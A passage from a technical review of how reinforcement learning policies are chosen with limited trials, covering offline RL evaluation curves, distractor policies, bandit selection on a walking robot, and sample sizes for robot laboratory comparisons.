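| Adaptive selection and fine-tuning | 15.0 | 17.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from testing the policies. Testing all the policies equally found one almost as good as the best initial policy, and combining selection with fine-tuning reduced regret by another 6.5 points at the smaller budget. Fine-tuning a badly chosen policy helped little and sometimes did harm. In some rows, regret rises with the budget because a larger budget also raises the ideal against which regret is measured.

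Bozkurt and colleagues' follow-up, *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, used 23 datasets and much larger budgets. Each round takes 5,000 steps, including 1,000 for testing. After giving every policy one round, the method fits a straight line to each policy's latest scores to forecast its score. It gives the next round to the policy whose forecast is the fewest standard errors below the best score so far.

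| Strategy | Regret, 750,000 steps | Regret, 1,000,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best initial policy, no fine-tuning | 71.1 | 71.4 |
| Fine-tune all policies equally | 39.2 | 36.9 |
| Fine-tune one random policy | 36.8 | 35.7 |
| Active selection and fine-tuning | 23.4 | 17.7 |

Choosing the best initial policy helps much less in these experiments, because most of the achievable performance comes from fine-tuning. The active method has trouble when no policy improves for a long time, because it keeps switching in search of one that does. At the larger budget, its regret was 35 on Swimmer and 46 on the four-legged Ant. With 750,000 steps, fine-tuning one random policy did better on three of the 23 datasets. Changing the number of past scores used in the forecasts also raised average regret by 1.3 to 5.6 points.

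Neither version uses similarity between policies, so a round on one policy doesn't change the forecasts for the other fifteen. Bozkurt and colleagues suggest adding similarity. The distances between policies would then need regular updating, because two policies that start out alike can become less similar as they train.

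## Offline reinforcement learning: rankings that change with the trial budget

Konyushkova and colleagues counted every episode their method used to choose among policies trained offline, from a fixed log of recorded data. Many papers on offline reinforcement learning include no such count. Researchers train an algorithm many times with different settings, such as learning rates and penalty strengths, run every policy in the simulator, and report the best score. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, object that researchers often don't report how many settings they tried. These simulator runs are trial episodes too, though usually in the same unperturbed environment that produced the log.

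In *NeoRL*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) chose the settings from recorded data alone on a set of benchmark tasks, and this hardly improved on choosing at random. A user who can run only one trial should therefore expect something close to the average policy, while the paper reports the best one.

### The expected best of b policies

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov propose reporting a curve instead of a single score. Their measure, Expected Online Performance, is the expected value of the best of $b$ policies picked at random. The budget $b$ counts policies, not episodes. They took the idea from language processing research. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) compared two text classifiers and found that logistic regression had higher expected accuracy when a researcher tried up to ten settings of each, while a convolutional neural network did better beyond that.

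One round of training is enough to estimate the whole curve. Suppose it produced $N$ policies with scores $x_1 \le x_2 \le \dots \le x_N$. A policy drawn at random scores no more than $x_i$ with probability $i/N$. If the $b$ draws are independent, all of them score no more than $x_i$ with probability $(i/N)^b$. Subtracting the probability that they all score no more than $x_{i-1}$ leaves the probability that the best of them is exactly $x_i$. The expected best score is therefore

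$$\hat\theta_b = \sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^b-\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^b\right].$$

If four policies score 10, 20, 30 and 60, then with $b = 1$ each score has a weight of 1/4, and the result is the mean, 30. With $b = 2$, the weights are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, and the result is 40.

Equation 6 in Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's paper has an extra factor of $1/N$ in front, which appears to be a misprint. With that factor, the formula would give 7.5 for $b = 1$, but the expected score of one random policy has to be the mean. Dodge and colleagues omit the factor and point out that their formula equals the mean when the budget is one.

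The formula also allows the same policy to be drawn twice. With four policies and two draws, this happens a quarter of the time and wastes a trial. A user who avoided repeats would try one of six possible pairs. The better score is 20 in one pair, 30 in two and 60 in three, for an average of 43.3.

| Policies tried | Expected best, repeats allowed | Expected best, no repeats |
| --- | --- | --- |
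| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 40 | 43.3 |
| 3 | 45.9 | 52.5 |
| 4 | 49.8 | 60 |

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the version with repeats is too low on average for any budget above one, provided the scores vary, and that the version without repeats is unbiased. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, simulated sets of 30 scores and found that, despite its bias, the version with repeats had the smaller mean squared error and led to fewer wrong conclusions about which of two text classifiers was better. They made that comparison with $b = N$, where the version without repeats is the highest score observed and so depends entirely on one lucky or unlucky setting. When $b$ is much smaller than $N$, repeats are rare and the two versions nearly agree.

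### Cloning against CQL on the Hopper task

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov applied the measure to scores published by Qin and colleagues. Qin and colleagues had generated their logs using policies trained in the simulator that earned about 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the best policy's return, with noise added to the policies' actions 20 per cent of the time. The logs imitate a company's records, which usually come from a competent but imperfect system that rarely experiments.

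The table gives expected best scores for five of the seven algorithms on Hopper, the one-legged robot. All five learn offline, from a log. Behavioural cloning imitates the actions in the log and ignores the rewards. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) estimates the return that each action leads to, and lowers its estimates for actions that the log doesn't support.

| Algorithm | 1 tried | 2 tried | 3 tried | 4 tried | 8 tried | All tried | Settings |
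| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning | 1,794 | 2,057 | 2,179 | – | – | 2,179 | 3 |
| CQL | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,072 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,832 | 30 |
| PLAS | 1,475 | 1,833 | 1,996 | 2,096 | 2,316 | 2,507 | 15 |
| CRR | 1,013 | 1,339 | 1,477 | 1,545 | 1,636 | 1,668 | 12 |
| BREMEN | 883 | 1,148 | 1,318 | 1,439 | 1,691 | 1,795 | 12 |

CQL's best score is 653 points higher than cloning's, but cloning leads by 21 points when one policy is tried and by 107 when three are tried. A paper that reported only the best scores would show only CQL's lead. CQL's advantage on this task comes entirely from searching over settings. Trying all 30 settings adds 1,059 points to CQL's average score, while trying all three adds 385 to cloning's. CRR and BREMEN also swap ranks when somewhere between four and eight policies are tried.

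Cloning's lead is less secure than the reversal suggests, because cloning had only three settings. Their scores, worked out from the table, were about 1,390, 1,813 and 2,179. If these are random draws from a wider range of settings, their average has a standard error of roughly 230 points, so a lead of 21 means little. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov write that cloning is best for budgets up to four, but cloning has no fourth policy, so the comparison at that budget is between the best of three cloning policies, at 2,179, and the expected best of four CQL policies, at 2,161.

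Allowing repeated draws also changes the ranking here. In the table, the score for trying every setting equals the best score, which is only possible without repeats, so the numbers don't follow the printed formula, which allows them. With repeats, the expected best of three falls to 2,055 for cloning and 2,060 for CQL, so CQL leads by 5 points, whereas in the published table it trails by 107. The correction is large for cloning because three random draws from its three policies usually include a repeat, while three draws from CQL's 30 rarely do.

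An algorithm's score at small budgets also depends on which settings the researcher puts on the list. Adding a fifth policy with a score of 0 to the earlier example lowers the expected score for one trial from 30 to 24, but the best score remains 60. A long list with some careless choices makes an algorithm look worse at small budgets without changing the result papers usually report.

In their own experiments, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov compared cloning, CQL and an algorithm called TD3+BC on simulated energy management, stock trading and industrial control, giving each algorithm the same number of settings. Cloning was again competitive when the budget was small. But an equal number of settings doesn't make the lists equally good. The ranges allow 24 combinations for cloning and 3,072 for CQL, even before counting CQL's discount factor, so a random CQL setting can go wrong in more ways. This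 is a disadvantage for a user who knows no more about good settings than the experimenters did, but not for one who already knows which settings work.

Each score in these experiments is an average over 100 evaluation episodes and three training seeds. Averaging over seeds makes the comparison between settings more reliable, but a user deploys only one policy. If scores differ much between seeds, testing each seed's policy separately would find a better one than the curve predicts.

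The same measure can compare methods that use recorded data to shortlist policies. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov use an invented example with ten policies to show why rank correlation is a poor way to compare them. One method ranks the policies in the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, where 1 is the best, and has a rank correlation of 0.76 with the true order. Another puts the best two first and lists the other eight backwards, for a correlation of −0.02. A user with one trial gets the fifth-best policy from the first method and the best from the second. When they tested real methods, the preferred one changed with the trial budget, and for small budgets picking at random was sometimes as good as any of them.

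### Four settings and a simulated search

Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, argue that papers in the field often solve different problems under the same name. They distinguish four:

| Problem | Before deployment | After deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | Train one policy, run no trials | Keep it fixed |
| Selection before deployment | Train several policies, try them and keep the best | Keep it fixed |
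| Selection after deployment | Train several policies, run no trials | Switch between them as returns come in |
| Offline-to-online | Train one policy, with limited interaction allowed | Continue training it |

When a policy is selected before deployment, a bad trial uses up part of the budget but its low return doesn't count towards performance, whereas it does count when selection happens after deployment. Jackson and colleagues find that most papers implicitly select before deployment, with no stated limit on the number of episodes.

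Researchers can also hide a search by choosing a new range of settings for every task. Jackson and colleagues therefore define a method as an algorithm together with a range for each setting. The ranges must stay the same for all datasets, so changing one creates a different method.

They then measure how well a method does when the number of trial episodes before deployment is limited:

1. Draw 20 combinations of settings at random from the method's range and train one policy with each.
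2. Run every policy for many episodes and record all the returns.
3. Draw eight of the 20 policies and let a UCB rule choose among them. Each pull draws a single recorded return from the policy it tries.
4. After every pull, find the policy with the highest estimated return and note its true average.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a total of 500 times and average the results.

Only the first two steps need a simulator. The rest use stored returns, so 500 searches take little more computation than one. Step 4 uses the policy's long-run average instead of its returns from the search, so the winner's curse doesn't inflate the curve.

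The nine datasets cover three walking or running robots, three versions of a pen-turning task for a robot hand, two mazes and a simulated kitchen. Jackson and colleagues chose this mix because many of the original papers had tested only robot movement and hand tasks.

None of the ten algorithms did well everywhere. ReBRAC had the highest score at some number of pulls on five of the nine datasets, and IQL on four. Outside the walking and running tasks, three algorithms that learn a model of the environment (MOPO, MOReL and COMBO) never ranked above sixth or beat behavioural cloning. Their original papers reported results only for robot movement.

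Jackson and colleagues combined parts of the two leading algorithms in a new one, TD3-AWR. Its curve was above ReBRAC's at every budget on six datasets and below it on one, and it was above IQL's on seven. On two of the datasets TD3-AWR did better even with few pulls, although it searches a wider range of settings than ReBRAC, which might be expected to hurt it when trials are scarce. The results that suggested the combination came from the same nine datasets, so these comparisons aren't an independent test of it.

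### Distractor policies

On some datasets, the chosen policy's performance rose, dipped and then recovered as the number of trials increased. To find out why, Jackson and colleagues examined many ReBRAC policies trained on one of the Hopper datasets. They found a group, which they call distractor policies, with mediocre average returns but higher best returns than consistently good policies.

Suppose five of eight policies return 90 every time. The other three are distractors that return 100 in half their episodes and 40 in the rest, for an average of 70. The UCB rule begins by trying each policy once, in random order.

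| Policies tried once | Chance of choosing a distractor | Expected value of the choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 38% | 82.5 |
| 4 | 60% | 78.0 |
| 8 | 88% | 72.5 |

Any distractor that happens to return 100 beats all the steady policies, and each new policy tried makes this more likely. After eight episodes, the search does worse than picking a policy at random. Further trials correct the mistake, because the UCB rule soon retries the lucky distractors and their averages fall towards 70.

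Jackson and colleagues simulated this first round for the real policies in 100,000 random orders, and the probability of preferring a distractor rose in the same way. The dip was also deeper when the search covered more policies. They conclude that the number of candidates should depend on how many trial episodes are available.

### Is a policy's value known after it has been tried?

Expected Online Performance can't show such a dip because it assumes that trying a policy reveals its value, so the best policy found can only improve as the user tries more. In the example with three distractors, it gives 82.5 for one policy and 90 for all eight, while the result of a search with one episode per policy falls from 82.5 to 72.5.

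| | Expected Online Performance | Clean Slate protocol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit of the budget | Policies tried | Episodes |
| Result of one trial | The policy's value | One noisy return |
| Regret among the policies tried | Zero | Included in the score |
| Effect of more trials | Never lowers the score | Can lower the score |

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov count policies so that researchers can decide how many episodes they need for a reliable estimate. This is reasonable in a simulator. After 100 episodes, a distractor's average has a standard error of 3 points, while its value is 20 points below that of the steady policies, so mistakes are very unlikely. A robot laboratory that can run only a few episodes per policy can't rely on its averages being this precise.

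The two measures agree when episodes are unlimited. The UCB search then finds the best of its eight policies, so its expected score equals the Expected Online Performance for $b = 8$, calculated without repeats. The right-hand end of a Clean Slate curve therefore isn't the score of the best policy trained. In the normal model, the best of eight policies averages 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 averages 1.87. Jackson and colleagues encourage others to try numbers other than eight.

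They say Kurenkov and Kolesnikov concluded that behavioural cloning outperforms all the alternatives. The original paper claimed only that cloning is often preferable when the budget is small. On Hopper, CQL clearly wins with enough trials. The two papers' rankings aren't directly comparable, because the papers use different datasets and ReBRAC appeared only in 2023.

Neither measure fully accounts for the harm a bad trial can do. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov acknowledge this for applications such as driving and healthcare, where harm during the search matters more than the best result it finds. The Clean Slate protocol counts every episode equally, whether it ends in a crash or a success.

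### What 500 repetitions leave out

Jackson and colleagues draw a 95 per cent confidence interval around each curve, based on the 500 simulated searches. *Unifloral* (Jackson, Berdica and Liesen), the code released with the paper, calculates such intervals by resampling the results of repeated searches, all of which use one fixed table of returns. The interval therefore describes how precisely the simulation has measured these 20 policies, and doesn't include the variation from training another 20.

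The difference is easiest to calculate for a single pull, when the chosen policy is random. Suppose the values of a method's policies have a standard deviation of 10 points. With 500 simulated searches, the simulated average has a standard error of $10/\sqrt{500} = 0.45$, which gives an interval of about ±0.9. But the average of 20 trained policies estimates the method's true average with a standard error of $10/\sqrt{20} = 2.2$, or about ±4.4, so the first interval is five times too narrow for the method's true average. Running 50,000 searches would shrink that interval to ±0.09 without reducing the uncertainty from training.

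This matters most for rankings. If two methods are equally good and each has 20 policies with this spread, their intervals will fail to overlap nearly 60 per cent of the time, wrongly suggesting that one method is better. ReBRAC led on five datasets and IQL on four, so a new set of trained policies could plausibly change which comes out ahead.

Resampling the 20 policies as well as the searches would give a more accurate interval at small budgets. It works less well for the best of many policies, because no resampled set can contain a policy better than the best one trained. Tang and colleagues tested such intervals on sets of 50 scores and found that, for the expected best of 20, 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only about 70 per cent of the time. The right-hand end of a Clean Slate curve shows the best of eight out of 20 policies, which is the same proportion as 20 out of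 50, so it would probably have a similar problem.

Even a correct interval for new policies would apply only to the log they were trained on. Another log collected by the same policy would contain different episodes, which could shift the performance of every policy trained on it in the same direction, and retraining on the original log can't reveal that shift.

### How many trials a good offline choice replaces

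*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, presents TOReL, a method for choosing a policy without any trials, and compares it with the Clean Slate search. TOReL trains several models of the environment on the recorded data, runs every candidate policy in these models, and picks the settings with the best predicted performance. The chosen policy is therefore zero-shot in the taxonomy above.

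The UCB search needed 16,000 additional online samples to find an equally good ReBRAC policy on HalfCheetah, 36,000 on Hopper, 7,700 on the pen task and 5,000 on a hammering task. On Walker2d, it did not find one within the budget tested. If a sample is one time step, the HalfCheetah figure is only 16 episodes, since each episode there lasts 1,000 steps. Running 16 episodes is trivial in a simulator but could take up a substantial part of a robot laboratory's budget.

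These results are more encouraging than Qin and colleagues' finding that choosing from recorded data hardly beats chance, but the predictions had a strong, statistically significant correlation with true returns in only 18 of 28 tuning tasks. In the other ten, a user would have had little reason to trust the ranking without running at least some of the policies.

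## A walking robot that chooses its level of caution while it walks

Full-length trials on a real robot are expensive, but trials can also be very short. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Zeng and Dixit, 2025) lets a four-legged robot switch among three policies up to five times a second, based on the reward each one has earned. In Jackson and colleagues' terms, this is selection after deployment, so a bad trial lowers the robot's performance in use.

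### Training for the worst episodes

The three policies differ in caution. Zeng and Dixit measure caution with conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. Suppose a fast policy returns 100 in eight of ten episodes and 10 in the two where it stumbles, while a careful policy always returns 70.

| Policy | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0.2$ |
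| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 82 | 64 | 10 |
| Careful | 70 | 70 | 70 |

At $\alpha = 1$ the CVaR is the ordinary mean, and the fast policy wins. The careful policy wins at any $\alpha$ below 0.6.

An algorithm that maximises CVaR directly learns little from good episodes. Zeng and Dixit instead maximise the mean return on the condition that the CVaR stays above a threshold:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)\ge\beta.$$

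The threshold $\beta$ follows the return that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ of recent episodes from the rest. The average return of those worst episodes can't exceed that value, so the policy always has bad episodes to improve. The baseline is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that maximises the mean return without this condition. All the policies trained on flat ground in a simulator, which took about 15 minutes.

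### Six levels of caution in eight simulated environments

Zeng and Dixit first compared PPO with policies at five levels of $\alpha$, from 0.05 to 0.75, using ten training seeds per level. Each policy ran in 1,000 parallel simulations of every changed environment.

| Change to the environment | Best policies |
| --- | --- |
| Drifting speed readings, delayed joint commands, rough ground, random pushes | Smaller $\alpha$ did better |
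| Changed friction, out-of-date observations | $\alpha = 0.25$ |
| Changed motor gain, 20-degree slope | PPO |

With drifting readings or delayed commands, the policy with $\alpha = 0.05$ had nearly twice the mean return and CVaR of PPO. The abstract reports this advantage for unseen environments in general, but it applies to two of the eight, and PPO was best in two others.

The ranking of the policies therefore changes with the environment, so trials could help in choosing one. But Zeng and Dixit tested each level of caution separately in this experiment, and they report results for the bandit only on the real robot. The simulator also reset the robots every 100 steps, so a robot that fell could lose at most 100 steps of reward.

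### Five hundred trials in a hundred seconds

The real robot was a Unitree Go2 with three policies: $\alpha = 0.05$, $\alpha = 0.25$ and PPO. In each trial, one policy controls the robot for ten steps, and the return is the reward it earns in them. The next trial goes to the policy with the highest score under a UCB rule that also estimates each policy's noise:

$$\bar x_k+\sqrt{\frac{2 s_k^2 L}{n_k}}+\frac{3RL}{n_k},\qquad L=\ln\frac{3Ke^2}{\delta}.$$

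Here $\bar x_k$ and $s_k^2$ are the mean and variance of policy $k$'s returns so far, $n_k$ is its number of trials, and $R$ is the range of possible returns. $L$ grows slowly with the total number of trials $e$, and $\delta$ is a small error probability. The variance term favors further trials of policies whose returns vary more. The range term compensates when a few similar returns make the variance estimate too low, and it shrinks faster than the variance term as trials accumulate.

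The robot takes 50 control steps a second, so a 10-step trial lasts 0.2 seconds. The budget of 5,000 steps allows about 500 trials in 100 seconds of walking, which is about a hundred times SMERL's budget of five episodes.

Zeng and Dixit don't give their values of $R$ and $\delta$, and the rule's behavior depends heavily on $R$. With $\delta = 0.05$ and an $R$ corresponding to 2 units of reward per second, the range term would still be 0.63 per second after 500 trials split evenly, about twice the largest difference between the policies on flat ground. With these values, the rule would have given the most cautious policy about a quarter of the trials. Zeng and Dixit's bandit dropped that policy much faster, so their $R$ was presumably much smaller. *A Framework for Fair Evaluation of Variance-Aware Bandit Algorithms* (2025) gives a similar score with an adjustable multiplier on the range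 term. Shrinking that term speeds up the choice but weakens the guarantee behind the rule.

The robot walked back and forth on flat ground, climbed a ramp, and crossed artificial turf with 11-centimetre soft cones hidden underneath. A trial on this "grass" succeeded if the robot stayed on its feet and followed commands for 80 seconds. The table combines these full-length tests of each policy with seven separate bandit runs per surface.

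| Surface | Policy | Success | Reward per second | Share of choices at 1,250 steps | Share at 5,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | $\alpha = 0.05$ | 100% | 1.05 ± 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Flat | $\alpha = 0.25$ | 100% | 1.31 ± 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Flat | PPO | 100% | 1.35 ± 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Ramp | $\alpha = 0.05$ | 55% | 0.95 ± 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Ramp | $\alpha = 0.25$ | 70% | 1.32 ± 0.32 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
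| Ramp | PPO | 30% | 1.18 ± 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Grass | $\alpha = 0.05$ | 85% | 1.01 ± 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Grass | $\alpha = 0.25$ | 60% | 1.14 ± 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Grass | PPO | 55% | 1.09 ± 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

On flat ground and the ramp, the bandit settled on the policy with the highest reward, but on the ramp it was still favouring PPO after 25 seconds, although PPO succeeded in only 30 per cent of the full-length tests. On grass, it dropped the most cautious policy and divided its choices between the other two.

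Some of the percentages can't be right as stated. Zeng and Dixit report 15 tests per policy on each surface, but 30, 55, 70 and 85 per cent of 15 aren't whole numbers, and rounding to the nearest 5 per cent wouldn't produce 30 or 70. All the percentages fit 20 tests. They give PPO's time upright on grass as 64.2 ± 36.0 seconds, but if tests stopped at 80 seconds, the standard deviation couldn't exceed about 33. They also write that PPO has the highest reward rate on grass, but the rate for $\alpha = 0.25$ is higher in their table of results.

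Zeng and Dixit also ran only one policy per level of caution on the robot, and they don't say how they picked it from the ten seeds. The hardware results therefore compare three particular policies.

### Reward and success disagree on grass

The bandit rejected the most cautious policy on grass because that policy earned the least reward per second, even though it was the best one if success means staying upright and following commands. Most of the reward comes from matching the commanded speed and turning rate, with deductions for things like tilting and jerky movement but none specifically for falling.

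A fall still costs the reward that the robot would have earned afterwards. In an 80-second test that can be a lot, but in a ten-step trial it is at most 0.2 seconds' worth. Multiplying each policy's reward per second by its average time upright gives a rough total for a full test on grass:

| Policy | Reward per second | Average time upright (s) | Approximate total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\alpha = 0.05$ | 1.01 | 77.0 | 78 |
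| $\alpha = 0.25$ | 1.14 | 59.2 | 67 |
| PPO | 1.09 | 64.2 | 70 |

With the same reward function, longer trials would probably have favoured the cautious policy. Trial length can therefore determine which policy wins, as well as how noisy the comparison is.

Very short trials can also make the bandit attribute a fall to the wrong policy. If PPO leaves the robot off balance and the bandit then switches, the next policy gets the low return. The UCB rule assumes that each policy's returns are independent draws from a fixed distribution, which isn't true when every trial starts in the posture in which the previous one ended.

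Counting falls instead of measuring reward wouldn't have solved the problem within this budget. If failures on grass happen at a constant rate, 100 seconds of walking split evenly among the three policies would include about half a failure on average, which is too few for any selection rule to identify the most reliable policy. Choosing by success would require more walking or some early warning of a fall.

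Another option is to choose by the CVaR of the returns. *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) covers such rules, both for earning reward during the trials and for finding the best arm. If reward rates on grass are roughly normally distributed across tests, with the standard deviations above, the worst quarter of tests would average 0.84 for $\alpha = 0.05$, 0.73 for $\alpha = 0.25$ and 0.53 for PPO, so the cautious policy would be chosen. The CVaR estimate would be noisier than a mean because it relies mainly on the worst quarter of the data.

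Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that their bandit doesn't account for the risk of failure or favour safer policies with lower rewards. But the safest policy isn't the best for every purpose. At a commanded speed of 1 metre per second, the robot sometimes stopped moving under the $\alpha = 0.05$ policy when a hidden cone trapped its foot. Someone who needs the robot to cross a field quickly might accept more falls, while someone whose robot carries fragile equipment probably wouldn't. Anyone who claims that selection improves robustness therefore has to say which quantity guided the choice.

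### What the trials cost

Selection regret depends only on the policy chosen at the end. Cumulative regret adds up what the robot lost during the trials by running worse policies:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{B}\,(v^*-v_{i_j}),$$

where $v^*$ is the value of the best policy and $v_{i_j}$ is the value of the policy used in trial $j$.

On the ramp, the best policy would earn 132 units of reward in 100 seconds. Splitting the time evenly among the three policies would lose 17 of those units, while splitting only the first ten seconds evenly and then staying with the best policy would lose 1.7. Both plans end with the same policy, so they would get the same score if it were measured only after selection.

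Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, use a medical and a commercial example to show when each kind of regret matters. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every bad treatment tested is given to a patient, so cumulative regret matters. A cosmetics company that tests several creams before selling one mostly cares about the cream it ends up with. A robot's situation is closer to the cosmetics test on a padded test track and to the medical trial on a rescue mission.

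The two aims conflict when the budget is large. To keep cumulative regret low, a rule should let the number of trials of bad policies grow only logarithmically with the budget, but to make the best final choice, it should give every policy a fixed share. Bubeck and colleagues proved that the lower the cumulative regret a rule guarantees, the higher its selection regret must be in some problems. With equal shares, selection regret falls exponentially as the budget grows, but under a standard UCB rule it can fall only as a power of the budget. At small and moderate budgets, however, rules designed for low cumulative regret can make the better final choice.

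Zeng and Dixit plot cumulative regret for their seven ramp runs. The average levels off, as it should once the bandit stops using the worse policies. But they measure regret in reward, so on grass, dropping the policy that failed least counts as an improvement, and failures need to be counted separately. At the success rates in the table, giving each policy 15 full-length tests on the ramp would produce about 22 failures, compared with 13 or 14 if the best policy ran all 45 tests, and the winning policy's score wouldn't include the eight or so extra failures.

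Some experiments automatically include what the robot loses by trying out policies, because it gets only one attempt. *Adapt On-the-Go* (Chen, Chada and colleagues, 2023) gave a robot several trained behaviours, such as walking, crouching and limping, and let it choose among them at every step of a single episode with no resets. Each behaviour has a value function, a network that predicts the behaviour's future reward from the robot's current state. The robot is more likely to choose behaviours with higher predicted rewards.

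These predictions tend to be too high in unfamiliar states, so before deployment Chen and colleagues train each value function to give higher values in states that its own behaviour visited and lower values in states that other behaviours visited. A robot that starts to limp would then tend to pick a behaviour that has visited similar states. The robot can also fine-tune the behaviours during deployment.

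In simulation, this method completed the task more than twice as fast on average as existing methods. A real Unitree Go1 used it to pull heavy luggage and move forward with roller skates on its front feet. The completion time includes time spent on unsuitable behaviours, so there is no separate score for performance after selection.

### Choosing among policies trained for different sizes of change

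Zeng and Dixit's policies are meant for different levels of risk. In *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022) instead trained policies for different amounts of change between training and deployment. These are meta-policies, which learn a new task by exploring it. In one task, a four-legged robot has to find a hidden target, and it can use what it learned in one episode to go straight there in the next. The targets are at most 0.5 away during training but up to 0.7 away in the tests.

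A meta-policy that prepares only for the training distances may never search far enough, while one that prepares for much larger distances wastes time when the target is near. Ajay and colleagues analysed this in a simplified problem. For a given true change, they proved that the extra regret from preparing for the wrong amount can be at least proportional to

$$c+\frac{1}{c}-2,$$

where $c^2$ is roughly the ratio of the true change to the one prepared for, when both are small. The expression is zero for a perfect match and 0.5 if the meta-policy prepared for four times too much or four times too little.

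The method trains nine meta-policies, whose allowances for change range from none to large. At test time, a bandit rule called Thompson sampling picks among them at random, favouring those that have done well so far. The rule has 250 trials, each of one or two episodes. Reward in the main tasks comes only from reaching the target, so choosing by reward doesn't favour a policy that moves well but fails the task.

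The comparison methods had no set of policies to choose from, so Ajay and colleagues let them use the same 250 trials for further training. This hardly changed their scores, because it added only ten rounds of training to the original 1,500.

Comparing the bandit's choice with meta-policies fixed in advance is more informative, because the set is the same in both cases. The bandit did better than always using a middle level or a high one, and the highest level did especially badly when the change was small. These results come from four training seeds. In a version of the task that rewards the robot for getting closer to the target, the middle level did about as well as the bandit, so the trials gave no measurable benefit.

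More closely spaced levels of caution improve the final choice but take longer to search. On a simple navigation task, selection took 30,000 time steps, after which the robot could solve each new task within 60 steps. In the setting Ajay and colleagues study, one search can serve many later tasks of the same kind. A robot that will face the new conditions only briefly may not save enough time to make up for the search.

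## Robot laboratories: when a few trials are enough to call one policy better

Zeng and Dixit's walking robot could fit 500 trials into 100 seconds because nobody had to reset anything between them, but a robot arm that folds towels needs a person to unfold the towel after every run. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *AnyRank*, put the usual number of hardware runs at 20 to 30 per policy. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, give a range of 10 to 60 and attribute the small numbers to the work of resetting the scene and the slowness of large policies.

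The total also grows with every task and every method. *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (2026) reports 20 runs per method on three tasks and 18 on a fourth, or 78 in all. At five minutes per run, testing one method takes most of a working day. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many runs. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), measuring one success rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 runs. With 20 runs, the margin can be as wide as 22 points.

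### Fourteen successes against seventeen

Suppose policy A succeeds in 14 of 20 runs and policy B in 17 of 20. B's observed success rate is 15 points higher, but a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 points in A's favour to 40 in B's. If both policies had a true success rate of 77.5 per cent, their results would still differ by at least three successes in 34 per cent of such experiments.

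Fisher's exact test, a standard and rather cautious test for such counts, gives a p-value of 0.45. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the policies are equally good, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. B would have needed to succeed in all 20 runs to reach that threshold against A's 14 successes. If the true success rates are 70 and 85 per cent, a conventional test needs about 120 runs of each policy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

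Even so, a laboratory that has to use one of the two should use B. If every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that B is the better policy is 86 per cent. The expected selection regret is about 1 percentage point for choosing B and about 15 for choosing A. The choice is easy because B costs no more to use than A. A claim that B's training method is an improvement needs stronger evidence, since others may build on that claim.

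### Picking, proving and ranking

The number of runs needed depends on what the laboratory wants to know. This example compares five policies with true success rates of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. I assumed that each policy gets the same number of runs. For the last two rows, I also assumed a fixed-size test with at most a 5 per cent chance of any false claim.

| Aim | Runs per policy | Total runs | Chance of success |
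| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick the best policy | 10 | 50 | 86% |
| Prove that it is the best | 75 | 375 | 80% |
| Prove the order of all five | 180 | 900 | 80% |

After 50 runs, the expected regret is only about 3 points, because a wrong choice is nearly always the second-best policy. Proving which policy is best takes more than seven times as many runs. Proving the full ranking takes even more, partly because the laboratory must also distinguish the middling policies from one another, which doesn't help someone who will use only the best one.

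Methods such as sequential halving suit the first aim. The methods in the rest of this section are for the other two, and they save runs by stopping early when the answer is clear.

### Why stopping at a lead is misleading

Hardware results arrive one at a time, so an experimenter may stop as soon as one policy pulls ahead and report a gap that might have closed again. In the example with two equal policies at 77.5 per cent, one leads by three or more after 20 runs in 34 per cent of experiments, but in 52 per cent one reaches a lead of three at some point during those runs.

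A significance test has the same problem if the experimenter repeats it as data come in, for example by running 20 trials, finding no significant difference, and testing again after 20 more. Testing at the 5 per cent level after half the runs and again at the end raises the false positive rate to about 8 per cent. With ten evenly spaced tests, it is about 19 per cent. When Snyder and colleagues simulated repeated use of Barnard's test, a common test of success rates for a fixed sample size, its false positive rate also exceeded 5 per cent.

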